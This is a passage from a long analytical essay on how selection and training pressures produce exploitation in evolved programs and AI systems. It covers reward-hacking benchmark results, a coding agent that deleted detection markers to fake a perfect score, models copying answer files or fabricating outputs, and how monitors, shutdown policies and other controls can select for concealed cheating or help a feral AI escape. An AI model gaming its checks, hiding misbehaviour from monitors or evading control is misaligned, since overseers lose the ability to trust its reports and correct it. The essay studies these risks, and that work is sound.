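where V is its real value and E is what it gains by exploiting the test. V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. V has variance 1 and E has variance 4, so variants differ more in how well they exploit the test than in how good they are. For a variant with score *s*,

expected V = *s* × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) = *s*/5.

About one variant in 80 scores 5 or more. A variant selected at exactly 5 has an expected V of 1 and an expected E of 4, so four fifths of its score comes from exploitation. There is also a 13% chance that its V is below zero, which would make it worse than the average variant.

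Suppose the breeder now selects more strongly and takes a variant that scores 10, which only about one in 260,000 variants does. Its expected V is 2 and its expected E is 8. Real value has gone up, but exploitation has gone up four times as much. This is still progress if exploitation is harmless, but if each unit of E does more than a quarter of a unit of damage, the damage outweighs the gain in V and stronger selection makes the result worse.

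A better test leaves less room for exploitation, which means a smaller variance for E. The table compares variants at the same point in the ranking, the bottom edge of the top 1.3%:

| Variance of E | Score S | Expected V | Expected E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0 |

The better tests produce better variants but give them lower scores, so a breeder who picked the test with the highest scores would end up with the worst test.

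Assuming normal distributions is also optimistic, because it makes enormous exploits extremely rare. Suppose instead that one variant in a thousand has a trick worth 20 extra points. Out of a million variants, the top thousand will then be almost exactly the thousand with the trick, and their average V will be about zero, no better than a random draw. If the breeder selects less strictly and keeps the top ten thousand, the average V rises to about 1.1, because most of those variants earned their places without the trick.

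### Exploits in digital evolution

Researchers who breed programs have run into such tricks for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts. Unlike Tierra, which had no target, many of these experiments used a proxy called a "fitness function", a formula that scores each variant and determines which ones reproduce.

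In the early 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across the ground, and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring. Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumpers and scored them on the height of their centre of gravity, but this sometimes produced motionless towers. He switched to measuring how far the lowest block rose from the ground, and got a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled head first and swung its foot into the air.

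GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by mutation and selection, scored candidates by the number of tests they passed. When researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, it produced a version that always returned an empty list. This version passed because the tests checked only whether anything was out of order. In another experiment, the scoring program compared each candidate's output with correct answers that the researchers had stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

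Charles Ofria's case looks most like deceit, although his organisms were short programs without intentions. He wanted to stop a population from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, he tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that his test always used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when those inputs appeared. He changed the inputs to match the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test by luck.

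Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. His first two attempts show how hard it is to judge a machine only by its outward behaviour if it behaves differently in tests than in normal use.

The collection can't show how common such exploits are, because the organisers picked a "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, and researchers had little reason to submit experiments that went as planned. Still, Lehman and colleagues thought a gap between the intended criterion and the actual one was probably the field's most common surprise. Most of the exploits were easy to fix once somebody had looked at the winning solutions. One exception involved physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The best-scoring arrangement put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists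 corrected their energy model, got another impossible answer and ended the collaboration.

### Reward hacking in language models

Training a language model can go wrong in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the score usually comes from tests that a correct program would pass. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes several kinds, including writing code that fits only the visible tests, interfering with the system that runs the tests, and neglecting unmeasured parts of the task.

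The most detailed rates come from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Each model worked in a sealed environment on jobs such as analysing logs or speeding up a program. It could finish every job honestly, but it could also take shortcuts. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. Thaman used fixed rules to search the record of each run for exploits, and a manual check of 50 flagged runs agreed with the results in 94% of cases.

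One task was to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which took about eight steps to do properly. OpenAI's o3 came across the grading system's answer file and copied the answers in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small statistical model. The submission system checked only for a model file and correctly formatted figures, so R1-Zero submitted an empty file and made up the figures.

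Thaman also made harder versions of the jobs, with the same shortcuts but more honest work. The table gives exploit rates for seven of the models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

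The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and the same pretraining. V3's later training relied mostly on examples, while R1-Zero's relied on reinforcement learning. This makes reinforcement learning a likely cause of the gap between 0.6% and 13.9%, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the two training processes also differed in other ways.

The rates rose on the hard tasks for all 13 models. Thaman attributes this to models exploiting a task when the shortcut is simpler than the honest solution, and Lehman and colleagues had said much the same about evolved programs. Under the score model, training on hard tasks could add to the problem, because when few attempts succeed honestly, attempts differ less in real value and exploitation explains more of the difference in their scores. If the variance of V falls from 1 to 0.25, the expected V for a score of 5 is only 0.29.

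Better tests cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Thaman restricted which files the models could read, protected the scoring code and checked intermediate steps. The share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. In the score model, these changes to the tests amount to reducing the variance of E.

A model that learns to exploit one test can go on to exploit others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three small models in an environment where they could override the program that checked their answers, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. One model's hacking rate on HumanEval rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. The model hacked HumanEval in a different way, by writing in the answers to the visible tests, so it had not just memorised one trick.

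The newest model in Thaman's study dates from late 2025. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave 20 hard coding tasks to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, and found that nearly every model tried at least once to obtain the answer instead of working it out.

These results are not comparable enough to show a trend. Gui counted attempts on tasks chosen for their difficulty, whereas Thaman's headline rates cover tasks with a fairly easy honest solution. *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer any general effect of model size from rates measured on different models. It suggests that a useful report would state what the model could inspect, how many runs there were and whether the behaviour persisted once the loophole was closed.

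### The crabs and the models

The empty list and R1-Zero's invented figures closely resemble the giant crabs in Dneprov's story in one respect, since all three met the criterion being applied but were useless for its intended purpose. None of the three required malice, and the crabs and the empty list arose without any understanding of the test.

The crabs also reproduce, whereas a language model in training is a single network with no offspring. Some research systems are closer to Cookling's island because they keep a population of AI agents and use test scores to decide which to build on. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code.

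The crabs need metal for each new copy, which leads them from the heaps to the food tins, the tent rings and finally Cookling's teeth. A model that cheats on a test has no similar need, because the exploit brings no further reward once the tests pass. The harm is usually that somebody trusts a wrong answer, but it may sometimes go further. Thaman cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to reward hack while training on coding tasks also showed deception and sabotage-like behaviour in some evaluations. Certain countermeasures reduced the effect.

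Developers can also repair the test, retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. Bud had no such option. He broke the mirrors of at least 150 crabs, but the other crabs promptly ate the damaged ones and built replacements. For a long time Cliff could rewind Sapphire, and he did so more than once when he disliked the results, but this was no use to him after the Phites had taken the processors.

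Retraining works only on exploits that somebody has noticed. Penalising those may lead training to favour the exploits developers miss, much as Ofria's second test favoured organisms that slipped through by chance. Thaman expects fixing the tests to bring diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle exploits. Reading a model's written reasoning helps, since 72% of the exploits by models that showed their reasoning came with an explicit rationale, but a developer who relied on the reasoning alone would have missed the other 28%.

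## Arms races and selection for resisting control

Cookling set the conditions on his island, and Cliff decided which Phites lived, but in an arms race nobody sets the conditions or chooses the survivors. A machine survives if it can cope with what its enemies are currently doing. Once enough machines can cope, the enemies change tactics, so a trait that helped in one round may be useless in the next.

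### Claws that look like people

*Second Variety* (Dick, 1953) describes an arms race in the ruins of France, late in a war between the Soviet Union and a United Nations force. The Soviets had almost won when the UN introduced claws, small metal spheres with spinning blades that hunt anything warm. UN soldiers wear a wrist tab whose radiation paralyses any claw that comes near. Automatic factories deep underground make the claws, and technicians on the Moon improve the designs at first. But the factories are too dangerous to visit, so people leave them alone, and they start to design new kinds of claw themselves. Taylor and Dorin consider the story the most explicit treatment of machine reproduction and evolution in early science fiction.

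The new kinds imitate people. Soldiers can shoot a metal sphere on sight, but they hesitate over Variety One, which looks like a wounded man on a crutch and begs to come inside. Variety Three looks like a thin boy called David, who carries a teddy bear and asks to walk along with any adult he meets. Once one of them gets into a bunker, it lets in hundreds more. The new kinds also have lead linings, so the tabs don't stop them.

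The survivors defend themselves with a list of known machine types. They have metal plates from two wrecks, numbered one and three, so they know that a second variety exists and begin to suspect each other. A soldier called Klaus shoots his comrade Rudi, who was human. A young woman called Tasso then shoots Klaus, who bursts into gears and wheels. Hendricks, the American major with them, assumes Klaus was the second variety. He tells Tasso how to find the secret Moon Base, and she leaves in the only ship. Later he finds a plate on Klaus's body, numbered four. Then a group of machines approaches him, including two copies of Tasso, which shows that she was a machine too.

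It is hard to say how much of this is selection. Factories make the claws, and Dick never explains how a factory would learn which of its claws had got into a bunker, or why it would then make more of them. The tabs put little selective pressure on the claws, because a paralysed claw recovers as soon as the soldier walks away. Soviet guns are a more likely source of selective pressure, since they destroy the claws they hit, but that affects the next generation only if the factories copy the survivors.

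The arms race also stops depending on people. Each variety comes from a different factory, and Tasso carries a bomb that can destroy a field full of the other varieties. As the Tassos reach for him, Hendricks takes some comfort in realising that the machines have begun to design weapons against each other.

### What a machine war might leave behind

Lem's *The Invincible* takes place long after a war of that kind. A spaceship lands on the desert planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship, the *Condor*. The crew finds immobile metal growths that look like bushes, and swarms of tiny flying machines. They come to believe that an alien ship landed there ages ago, that its machines went on reproducing without their makers, and that the machines fought until only these two forms remained. MIT Press's introduction to a foreword by the critic N. Katherine Hayles, *Stanisław Lem's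 Prescient Vision of Artificial Life* (2020), describes the machines as "perhaps the survivors" of a robot war.

One of the tiny machines alone is harmless and can do little. When something threatens them, they gather into enormous clouds and produce electromagnetic fields strong enough to erase a person's memory, which is how the *Condor*'s crew died. The clouds have no strategy and only react. The humans attack them with heavier and heavier weapons, without success. The navigator, Rohan, finally walks through the machines' territory unharmed by staying calm and wearing a device that hides his brain activity.

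Military theory offers one reason why small, simple machines might win. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out that if every unit can attack any enemy unit, the strength of a side is

(effectiveness of each unit) × (number of units)².

Suppose the metal in 10 large machines would make 1,000 small ones. The small machines would outnumber the large ones 100 to 1, so they would win unless each large machine destroyed small ones more than 100², or 10,000, times as fast as a small one destroyed large ones. A better brain would have to make each large machine far more effective to offset that advantage. The rule breaks down when one weapon can hit many targets at once, as Tasso's bomb can.

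Lem's lesson is that selection need not favour intelligence. A brain uses material and energy, and a lineage that can survive without one may do better to lose it. But some arms races do favour complexity. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes experiments in Avida, a digital world of self-copying programs much like Tierra. A parasite there can infect a host only if they perform at least one of the same tasks, so a host can escape by changing its tasks. The researchers tried every possible single mutation on the most common host program from each population, looking especially for mutations that swapped one task for another, because these let a host escape without first adding something new. Hosts that evolved alongside parasites became more complex and more capable of useful change.

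In Avida, the fighting favors hosts that escape by doing something new, while on Regis III it favors machines that are numerous and take little to build.

### The Upside-down Evolution

Lem returned to the subject in the 1980s with *The Upside-down Evolution*, written as a review of an imaginary twenty-first-century military history. In this history, weapons become so expensive that armies can afford only a few, which make easy targets. The generals also notice that most of a soldier's work takes no more intelligence than an insect has. They replace soldiers with swarms of synthetic insects, or "synsects", and abandon artificial intelligence for artificial instinct. One swarm carries a nuclear weapon in pieces, which come together only at the target.

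The title refers to the direction of change. Life began small and simple, and some lineages became large and intelligent, but Lem's weapons become smaller and simpler. People choose these weapons, so this is closer to a breeder scenario than to Regis III. Still, each army has to respond to the other, and neither intends the result, which is that nobody can tell war from peace. A crop failure or a cattle disease might be bad luck or an attack. Lem returned to this material in his novel *Peace on Earth* and moved the arms race to the Moon, where the weapons develop without supervision.

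### Imperfect control

A safety measure can also drive an arms race, because it removes some variants and the next generation descends from those it misses.

Antibiotics are the standard example of control selecting for resistance. In *‘Evolution-Proofing’ Antibacterials* (2014), Ross-Gillespie and Kümmerli review eighty years and dozens of drugs, and find that reports of resistance soon followed each launch. Bacteria live in huge populations and swap genes, so resistant mutants turn up regularly, and they spread because the drug kills their competitors.

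Müller, Steels and Szathmáry apply this to evolvable AI in their PNAS article. They argue that any control that is less than 100% efficient will select for the ability to get around it, in a passage Boudry quotes at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI systems has to be "absolute and complete".

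To see how fast this can happen, take a measure that removes 99% of ordinary variants and 50% of resistant ones. One in a hundred ordinary variants survives each round, and one in two resistant variants, so the ratio of resistant to ordinary rises by a factor of

0.50 / 0.01 = 50.

If resistant variants begin as one in a million, they outnumber the ordinary ones by about six to one after four rounds.

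The ratio alone doesn't tell us whether the measure is working, because that also depends on how quickly the survivors multiply. The table starts with a billion ordinary variants and a thousand resistant ones, and lets the survivors multiply tenfold after each round:

| Round | Ordinary | Resistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | about 1 billion |
| 1 | 100,000,000 | 5,000 | about 100 million |
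| 2 | 10,000,000 | 25,000 | about 10 million |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 1,125,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 625,000 | 725,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 3,125,000 | 3,135,000 |
| 9 | 1 | 1,953,125,000 | about 2 billion |

The total population falls by more than 99.9% over the first four rounds, so the measure looks successful to anyone who counts only the total. By the ninth round, the population is almost twice its original size, and the measure removes only half of it each time.

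If the survivors multiply more slowly, the measure succeeds. When they grow by a factor of 1.5 between rounds, the number of resistant variants is multiplied by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 each round and eventually reaches zero. The measure does not have to be perfect, but it has to keep the resistant variants from replacing their losses, which here means keeping growth below a doubling per round. Smallpox, the only infectious disease that Quillette credits humans with eradicating, disappeared although the vaccination campaign never reached everyone.

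Defenders have two other advantages. They can act early, while the population is small, which helps greatly because selection can only favour resistance that already exists. If one variant in a million is resistant, a population of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing any. Defenders can also combine measures. If one variant in a million resists each of two measures, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in a trillion resists both, so a population of a billion probably contains none. Ross-Gillespie and Kümmerli also reject the idea that resistance is wholly inevitable.

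The arithmetic therefore doesn't require absolute control, though demanding it makes more sense if nobody knows how fast an AI lineage would grow or how much it already varies. A new safety measure might look effective for several rounds before anyone learned either of these things.

### Four decades of computer viruses

Boudry accepts much of the argument. He thinks a feral AI would be very hard to eliminate, and somebody will probably release one eventually, by accident or on purpose. He doesn't think this would be the end of the world, and his main evidence is the history of computer viruses.

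Computer viruses have circulated since the 1980s. Early antivirus programs searched files for sequences of bytes from known viruses, so, like the list of varieties in Dick's story, they could miss new kinds. Around 1990, programmers began to write viruses that encrypted themselves with a new key for each copy and rearranged the short routine that decrypted them, so two copies of the same virus might have hardly any bytes in common. Defenders responded by running suspicious programs inside a simulated computer until they decrypted themselves, and then searching them for the known sequences.

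Boudry argues that this has gone on for decades without a permanent winner or a true catastrophe. He expects the same of feral AI, and adds that parasites rarely wipe out their host species and predators rarely eat all their prey. But parasites can still kill individual hosts. The rabies virus, which the HUN-REN Centre mentions as proof that manipulation doesn't take much intelligence, kills almost everyone who develops symptoms. It persists because an infected animal can bite others before it dies.

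The history supports Boudry's claim that viruses don't reach every computer, but only partly supports his explanation that defenders catch up long before then. In January 2003, the Slammer worm doubled its numbers about every 8.5 seconds and within ten minutes had infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet, about 75,000 in all. No defender could have reacted in time. But Slammer could exploit only one flaw, for which Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, and it soon ran out of machines that still had the flaw.

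In May 2017, WannaCry locked the files on computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Its code checked for a certain web address before it ran, and a researcher slowed the outbreak dramatically by registering that address. Within days, versions without the check appeared. Imperfect control had favoured the versions that escaped it, as the biologists would predict, although people had made the change by editing the code.

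That is typical. A virus that re-encrypts itself changes its appearance, within limits its programmer set, but it doesn't acquire new ways to break into computers. We can therefore learn a good deal from the record about human attackers and defenders, but very little about open-ended evolution among programs.

### If the replicator can reason

The attackers in this history could already reason, and civilisation survived them. But they wrote their programs in advance, and a program that met an unexpected obstacle could not get past it until a person changed the program. A feral AI might be able to make the change itself. Slammer could spread no further once it ran out of machines with the one flaw it exploited, whereas a system that could search for flaws would look for another.

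Reasoning also removes some of the defenders' advantages in the arithmetic above. A system could study a new control and work out a way around it, so no resistant variant has to exist in the population beforehand. Combining measures also gives less protection. A bacterium usually needs a separate change to resist each drug, but an AI that stole an administrator's password might get past several controls at once, so the defender could no longer multiply together the small probabilities of each control failing.

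Controls can also fail through the people who run them. Müller and colleagues argue that a system able both to deceive and to act on its own would gain leverage over humans, and might use it to obtain the means to replicate. David and his teddy bear exploit a weakness of that kind, since the soldiers' bunkers are secure until somebody opens the door.

More intelligent programs are harder to hide, however. The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single network packet. A model with a terabyte of weights is over 2.5 billion times larger and needs a rack of someone's expensive processors. If defenders hunted feral AI by looking for large transfers and stolen computing time, the smaller copies would tend to survive. The lineage might then lose some of its intelligence, as Lem's machines did, while becoming harder to find. It could still be a nuisance, but it would be less able to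 invent ways around new controls.

Defenders would have AI as well, and Boudry wants docile systems to hunt the feral ones. He makes an exception for a system that improves itself too fast for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible. In a footnote he allows another exception to his rule that arms races rarely end in extinction: prehistoric humans wiped out several species of large animals. He replies that those animals were far less intelligent than humans, while a feral AI would have to compete with domesticated ones. That is a good answer if the feral system descends from an old or freely downloadable model, because the defenders will have better models and far more hardware, but a poor one if the system that escapes is the most capable in existence.

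### What repeated training can do without reproduction

Part of this mechanism works even if no machine copies itself. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for visible misbehaviour during training can teach it to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

Training a model on attempts that pass a monitor could select for cheating that resists detection. Suppose a developer has a model attempt many tasks, discards the failures and any attempts in which a monitor detects cheating, and trains the next version to imitate the rest. The monitor catches 99% of crude cheating and 50% of subtle cheating, and all the cheating it misses counts as success. If each new version uses each kind of cheating as often as it appears in the training examples, the ratio of subtle to crude cheating rises fiftyfold per round.

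Both kinds of cheating also compete with honest work. On tasks where 90% of honest attempts succeed, the ratio of honest work to subtle cheating grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each round, and both kinds of cheating gradually disappear. On tasks where only 20% succeed, subtle cheating grows relative to honest work by a factor of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 each round. A faulty monitor that is harmless on easy tasks can therefore select for concealment on hard ones.

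In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects to calling this deception. A moth with misleading wing patterns has no idea what it is doing, but its genes become more common if the patterns fool predators. A language model in use doesn't get copied more for misleading somebody. Boudry quotes Drexler's remark that selection in machine learning operates on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive.

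He is right that hidden cheating is no evidence of a will to survive. But training can select for hidden cheating without any such motive, as long as cheating scores higher when it stays hidden.

Other parts of the mechanism do require reproduction. The resistant variants in the table recover because the survivors multiply on their own. A model's weights stop changing when the developer stops training it. If concealment appears, the developer can go back to an earlier saved copy, which a doctor can't do with an infection. Training alone also won't spread a model to computers whose owners don't want it.

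The two processes could also happen one after the other. Resistance can't spread through evolution until a resistant mutant appears, but a model that had learned in training to get past its monitors would already be resistant to some controls when it first copied itself.

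## Machines that design their successors

Tierra's programs and Dneprov's crabs changed by accident, and selection kept the changes that worked. A machine that designs its own successor can avoid most of this trial and error because, like the human engineers Lem described, it can choose changes for their expected effects.

Designing changes could take far fewer trials than making them at random, because almost all possible programs would crash or loop forever. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) calculates that the number of programs that would fit into a terabyte of memory has more than two trillion digits. If, for example, one in 1,000 random changes improves a working program, while one in five of a competent designer's changes does, ten successive improvements take about 10,000 random trials or 50 designed ones.

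Like fine-tuned models, designed successors can inherit what earlier versions learned. A designer, human or machine, can also copy a working part, such as a search tool, from an unrelated line of systems, whereas an owl can't acquire a bat's sonar. Mistakes spread in the same ways, and a successor may not serve the purposes of the machine that designed it, let alone those of people.

### Wright and Campbell

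S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* appeared in the magazine *Weird Tales* in 1929. According to HiLobrow's *Radium-Age Robots*, it has three episodes, and in the first a distinguished scientist addresses the British Association for the Advancement of Science. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes how the story's machines stop needing people to service them, begin to design their own offspring and finally replace humanity. Wright treats this as the next stage of evolution, which only "a war sufficiently disastrous to destroy the world's machinery" could have prevented. He compares people of the early twentieth century to the first ape that pulled branches together for shelter and could not have foreseen a cathedral.

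*The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932) describes the design process in much more detail. By 2538, machines do all the necessary work, and the human population has fallen from nearly ten billion to two million. Machines reason without error but can't make the intuitive leaps that people still make. When aliens invade, the machines pool their knowledge to build a better scientist, F-1. All the knowledge of the existing science-machines fills less than a tenth of its memory. Roal, a human scientist, wonders aloud why the electron in a hydrogen atom never falls into the proton. F-1 works out the physics from his hint and builds F-2, which runs on a far greater source of energy.

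F-1 burns out its generators in the process. F-2 decides that its own type is better and that F-1 isn't worth repairing, so it dissolves F-1. It then makes more machines, but too late to stop the aliens from killing every living thing on Earth except Roal and one colleague. Finally, F-2 builds a giant power plant and uses it to create a sphere of pure force. The sphere tells F-2 that machines made of matter are inefficient and that it "can exist quite alone". It then fires at F-2, which dodges and destroys the sphere with a beam from the power plant. A second sphere is benevolent and sends the aliens home unharmed.

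Taylor and Dorin consider this story more optimistic than Wright's, because people and machines cooperate and the aliens do the killing. But the first sphere is an early example in fiction of self-design going wrong. F-2 gave it more intelligence and did not know what it would do until it attacked. F-2 survived only because it still controlled a more powerful weapon. The second sphere remarks that F-2 had come close to destroying everything, but Campbell never explains what F-2 changed between the two attempts.

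In his later story *The Machine* (1935), published under the name Don A. Stuart, a machine keeps its original purpose through every redesign. A humanlike race on another planet builds a thinking machine and asks it to make better versions of itself. The resulting machine looks after them so well that they lose their intelligence and civility and begin to worship it. It decides that its presence harms them and leaves so that they can learn to live on their own again. The makers had asked only for better versions, and they were lucky that the improved machine still cared about them. The two stories differ over whether a successor keeps its designer's aims, and neither gives a reason why it should.

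### Harris's tree of designs

Biologists have a theorem about when selection raises average fitness. If offspring are exactly like their parents, the statistician Ronald Fisher showed, average fitness rises each generation by

Var(f) / mean(f),

where f is fitness and Var(f) measures how much it varies in the population. If half a population has fitness 1 and the other half 3, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation has a mean of 2.5. When offspring differ from their parents, the average difference adds a second term. In biology this term is usually small, but an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. If the successors in this example are on average 0.7 less fit than their parents, the mean falls to 1.8 even though selection is working normally.

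Harris therefore drops the usual model, in which small mutations can reverse one another. He arranges all possible programs in an infinite tree. Each program's possible successors branch off from it, and no branch leads back to an earlier program. Two quantities govern what happens:

- Q_nm is the probability that program m, if it designs anything, designs program n. This depends on how program m works, and people do not control it.
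- f_m is the fitness of program m, meaning the computing resources that people allot to its descendants.

If y_m(t) is the amount of program m running in generation t, the next generation contains

y_n(t+1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t).

If a program has fitness 2 and designs X three quarters of the time and Y the rest, it leaves 1.5 units of X and 0.5 of Y.

Fitness need not rise under these rules. If each program has only one possible successor, selection cannot act, and if every successor is worse than the last, fitness can fall to zero. Campbell's line of machines from F-1 to the spheres is close to the single-successor case, and would have ended badly without F-2's second try.

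Where the tree does branch, long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's whole line of descendants multiplies per generation. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but designs successors with fitness 1, while program B and all its successors have fitness 1.5. Starting from one unit each, A's line reaches 3 after one generation and B's reaches 1.5, so anyone who kept only the program with the best immediate results would discard B. But A's line stays at 3, while B's grows to 2.25, then 3.4, and makes up 95% of the total by the tenth generation.

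He needs two more assumptions to guarantee that fitness approaches its maximum. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only locked copies. If η is 10%, at least a tenth of each unlocked program's descendants are locked, so the unlocked population can multiply at no more than 90% of the maximum rate. Locked copies of the best designs multiply at very nearly the full rate and eventually crowd out everything else.

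Developers could imitate locking by saving old models and continuing to run them. But the theorem also requires a copy's fitness to stay the same forever, and the tasks people want done will change. Under the weaker assumption that each program has a probability η of designing something at least as fit as itself, average fitness need not converge, but its long-run geometric mean is at least η times the maximum fitness.

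If fitness has no upper limit, even locking isn't enough. A new program may be so successful that it swamps all the earlier locked copies, and then produce mostly worthless successors. If this keeps happening, a large share of the population can repeatedly have a fitness near zero while average fitness reaches new highs.

### When fitness is not what people want

Fitness in this model is what people reward, which may not be what benefits them. Harris proves that if average benefit varies smoothly with fitness and has upper and lower limits, average benefit settles at the level that corresponds to maximum fitness, which might be excellent or terrible. If harm has no limit, rare failures can outweigh everything else. For example, if one program in a million does ten million times as much harm as a normal program does good, the average benefit per program is about 1 − 10 = −9 times that of a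 normal program.

He also considers evaluators whom a program can fool. In this version of the model, fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and deception, which programs inherit independently. Under locking and limited fitness, selection drives both to their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, the population's fitness approaches 13. An honest program of the highest capability has a fitness of 10, so an equally capable but fully deceptive program gains on it by a factor of 1.3 per generation, or about 190 over 20 generations.

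The result depends on deception increasing fitness. If evaluators shut down every deceiver they caught, a deceiver's average fitness would be 13(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of getting caught. Honesty would be the fitter strategy once *p* exceeded 3/13, or about 23%. But just as antibiotics can select for resistant bacteria, these shutdowns could select for deceivers that are harder to catch.

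Harris instead suggests allotting resources by performance on a well-defined computational task rather than by human judgment. This would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, though he acknowledges that reward hacking would continue. The advice comes from a very simple model, in which programs can't communicate, form alliances or adjust their designs in response to people or to one another. The model's tree structure also rules out merging code from different lines of programs. In practice, a trick for fooling evaluators could spread between lines as easily as a useful tool.

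### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can find such proofs for realistic programs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

Their system breeds coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it, which gives the model its tools and instructions. The model never changes, so an agent that improves itself rewrites only the surrounding code. The process works like this:

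1. The archive starts with one simple agent. It can run commands and view or overwrite whole files.
2. A fixed rule picks a parent at random from the archive. An agent's odds rise with its test score and fall with the number of offspring it already has, but never reach zero.
3. The parent examines records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it does well enough, it moves on to larger sets.
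5. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The rest are discarded.

The main experiments each ran for 80 rounds. The agents invented more precise ways to edit files. They also made several attempts at a task and used another model to pick the best attempt. The table gives the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, which uses real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

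| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet substituted | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini substituted | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The last four rows are good evidence that the agents learned something general, because evolution had not used those models or benchmarks to choose the agents. The Polyglot result also shows why such checks matter. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. Because the best agent was chosen for its score on those 50 tasks, that score partly reflected luck and skill specific to them.

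Zhang and colleagues tried removing parts of the system. When the original agent designed all the others, early gains soon tapered off, so improving the designers helped too. When each new agent could build only on the latest one, a single bad change held back everything after it. On SWE-bench, the line that led to the best agent included two agents that scored worse than their parents. This fits Harris's point about lineages. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), applies the idea directly by using the productivity of an agent's whole family of descendants to guide its search.

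In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in the language model. During long tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result without using the tool. For example, it might report that all the tests had passed when it had not run any. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers whenever the agent used a tool. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. Agents could score up to 2 points, for avoiding such inventions and for using real tools throughout.

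One agent scored 1.67 with an honest partial solution. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It had deleted the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone, so the detector had nothing to find even though the fault remained. The researchers had already hidden the checking functions from the agents, because this kind of cheating was more common when agents could read them.

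The cheating agent makes Harris's advice look less reassuring. The test involved no human judgment, but the agent still misled the researchers about whether the fault remained by deleting the markers, until they read the code. This exploit is also more serious than the empty list that GenProg returned, because the agent was part of a system that designs its successors. Its offspring would inherit code without the markers, and its perfect score made it more likely to become a parent.

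The researchers ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and the archive let them trace each change to its source. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour. But they did not approve changes one by one before the system tested them and chose new parents.

### Agents that learn bad habits

An agent can also change without rewriting any code, by keeping a record of its actions and their results. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested whether such a record can undo good behaviour learned in training. They put the record in the agent's prompt, so the model's weights didn't change.

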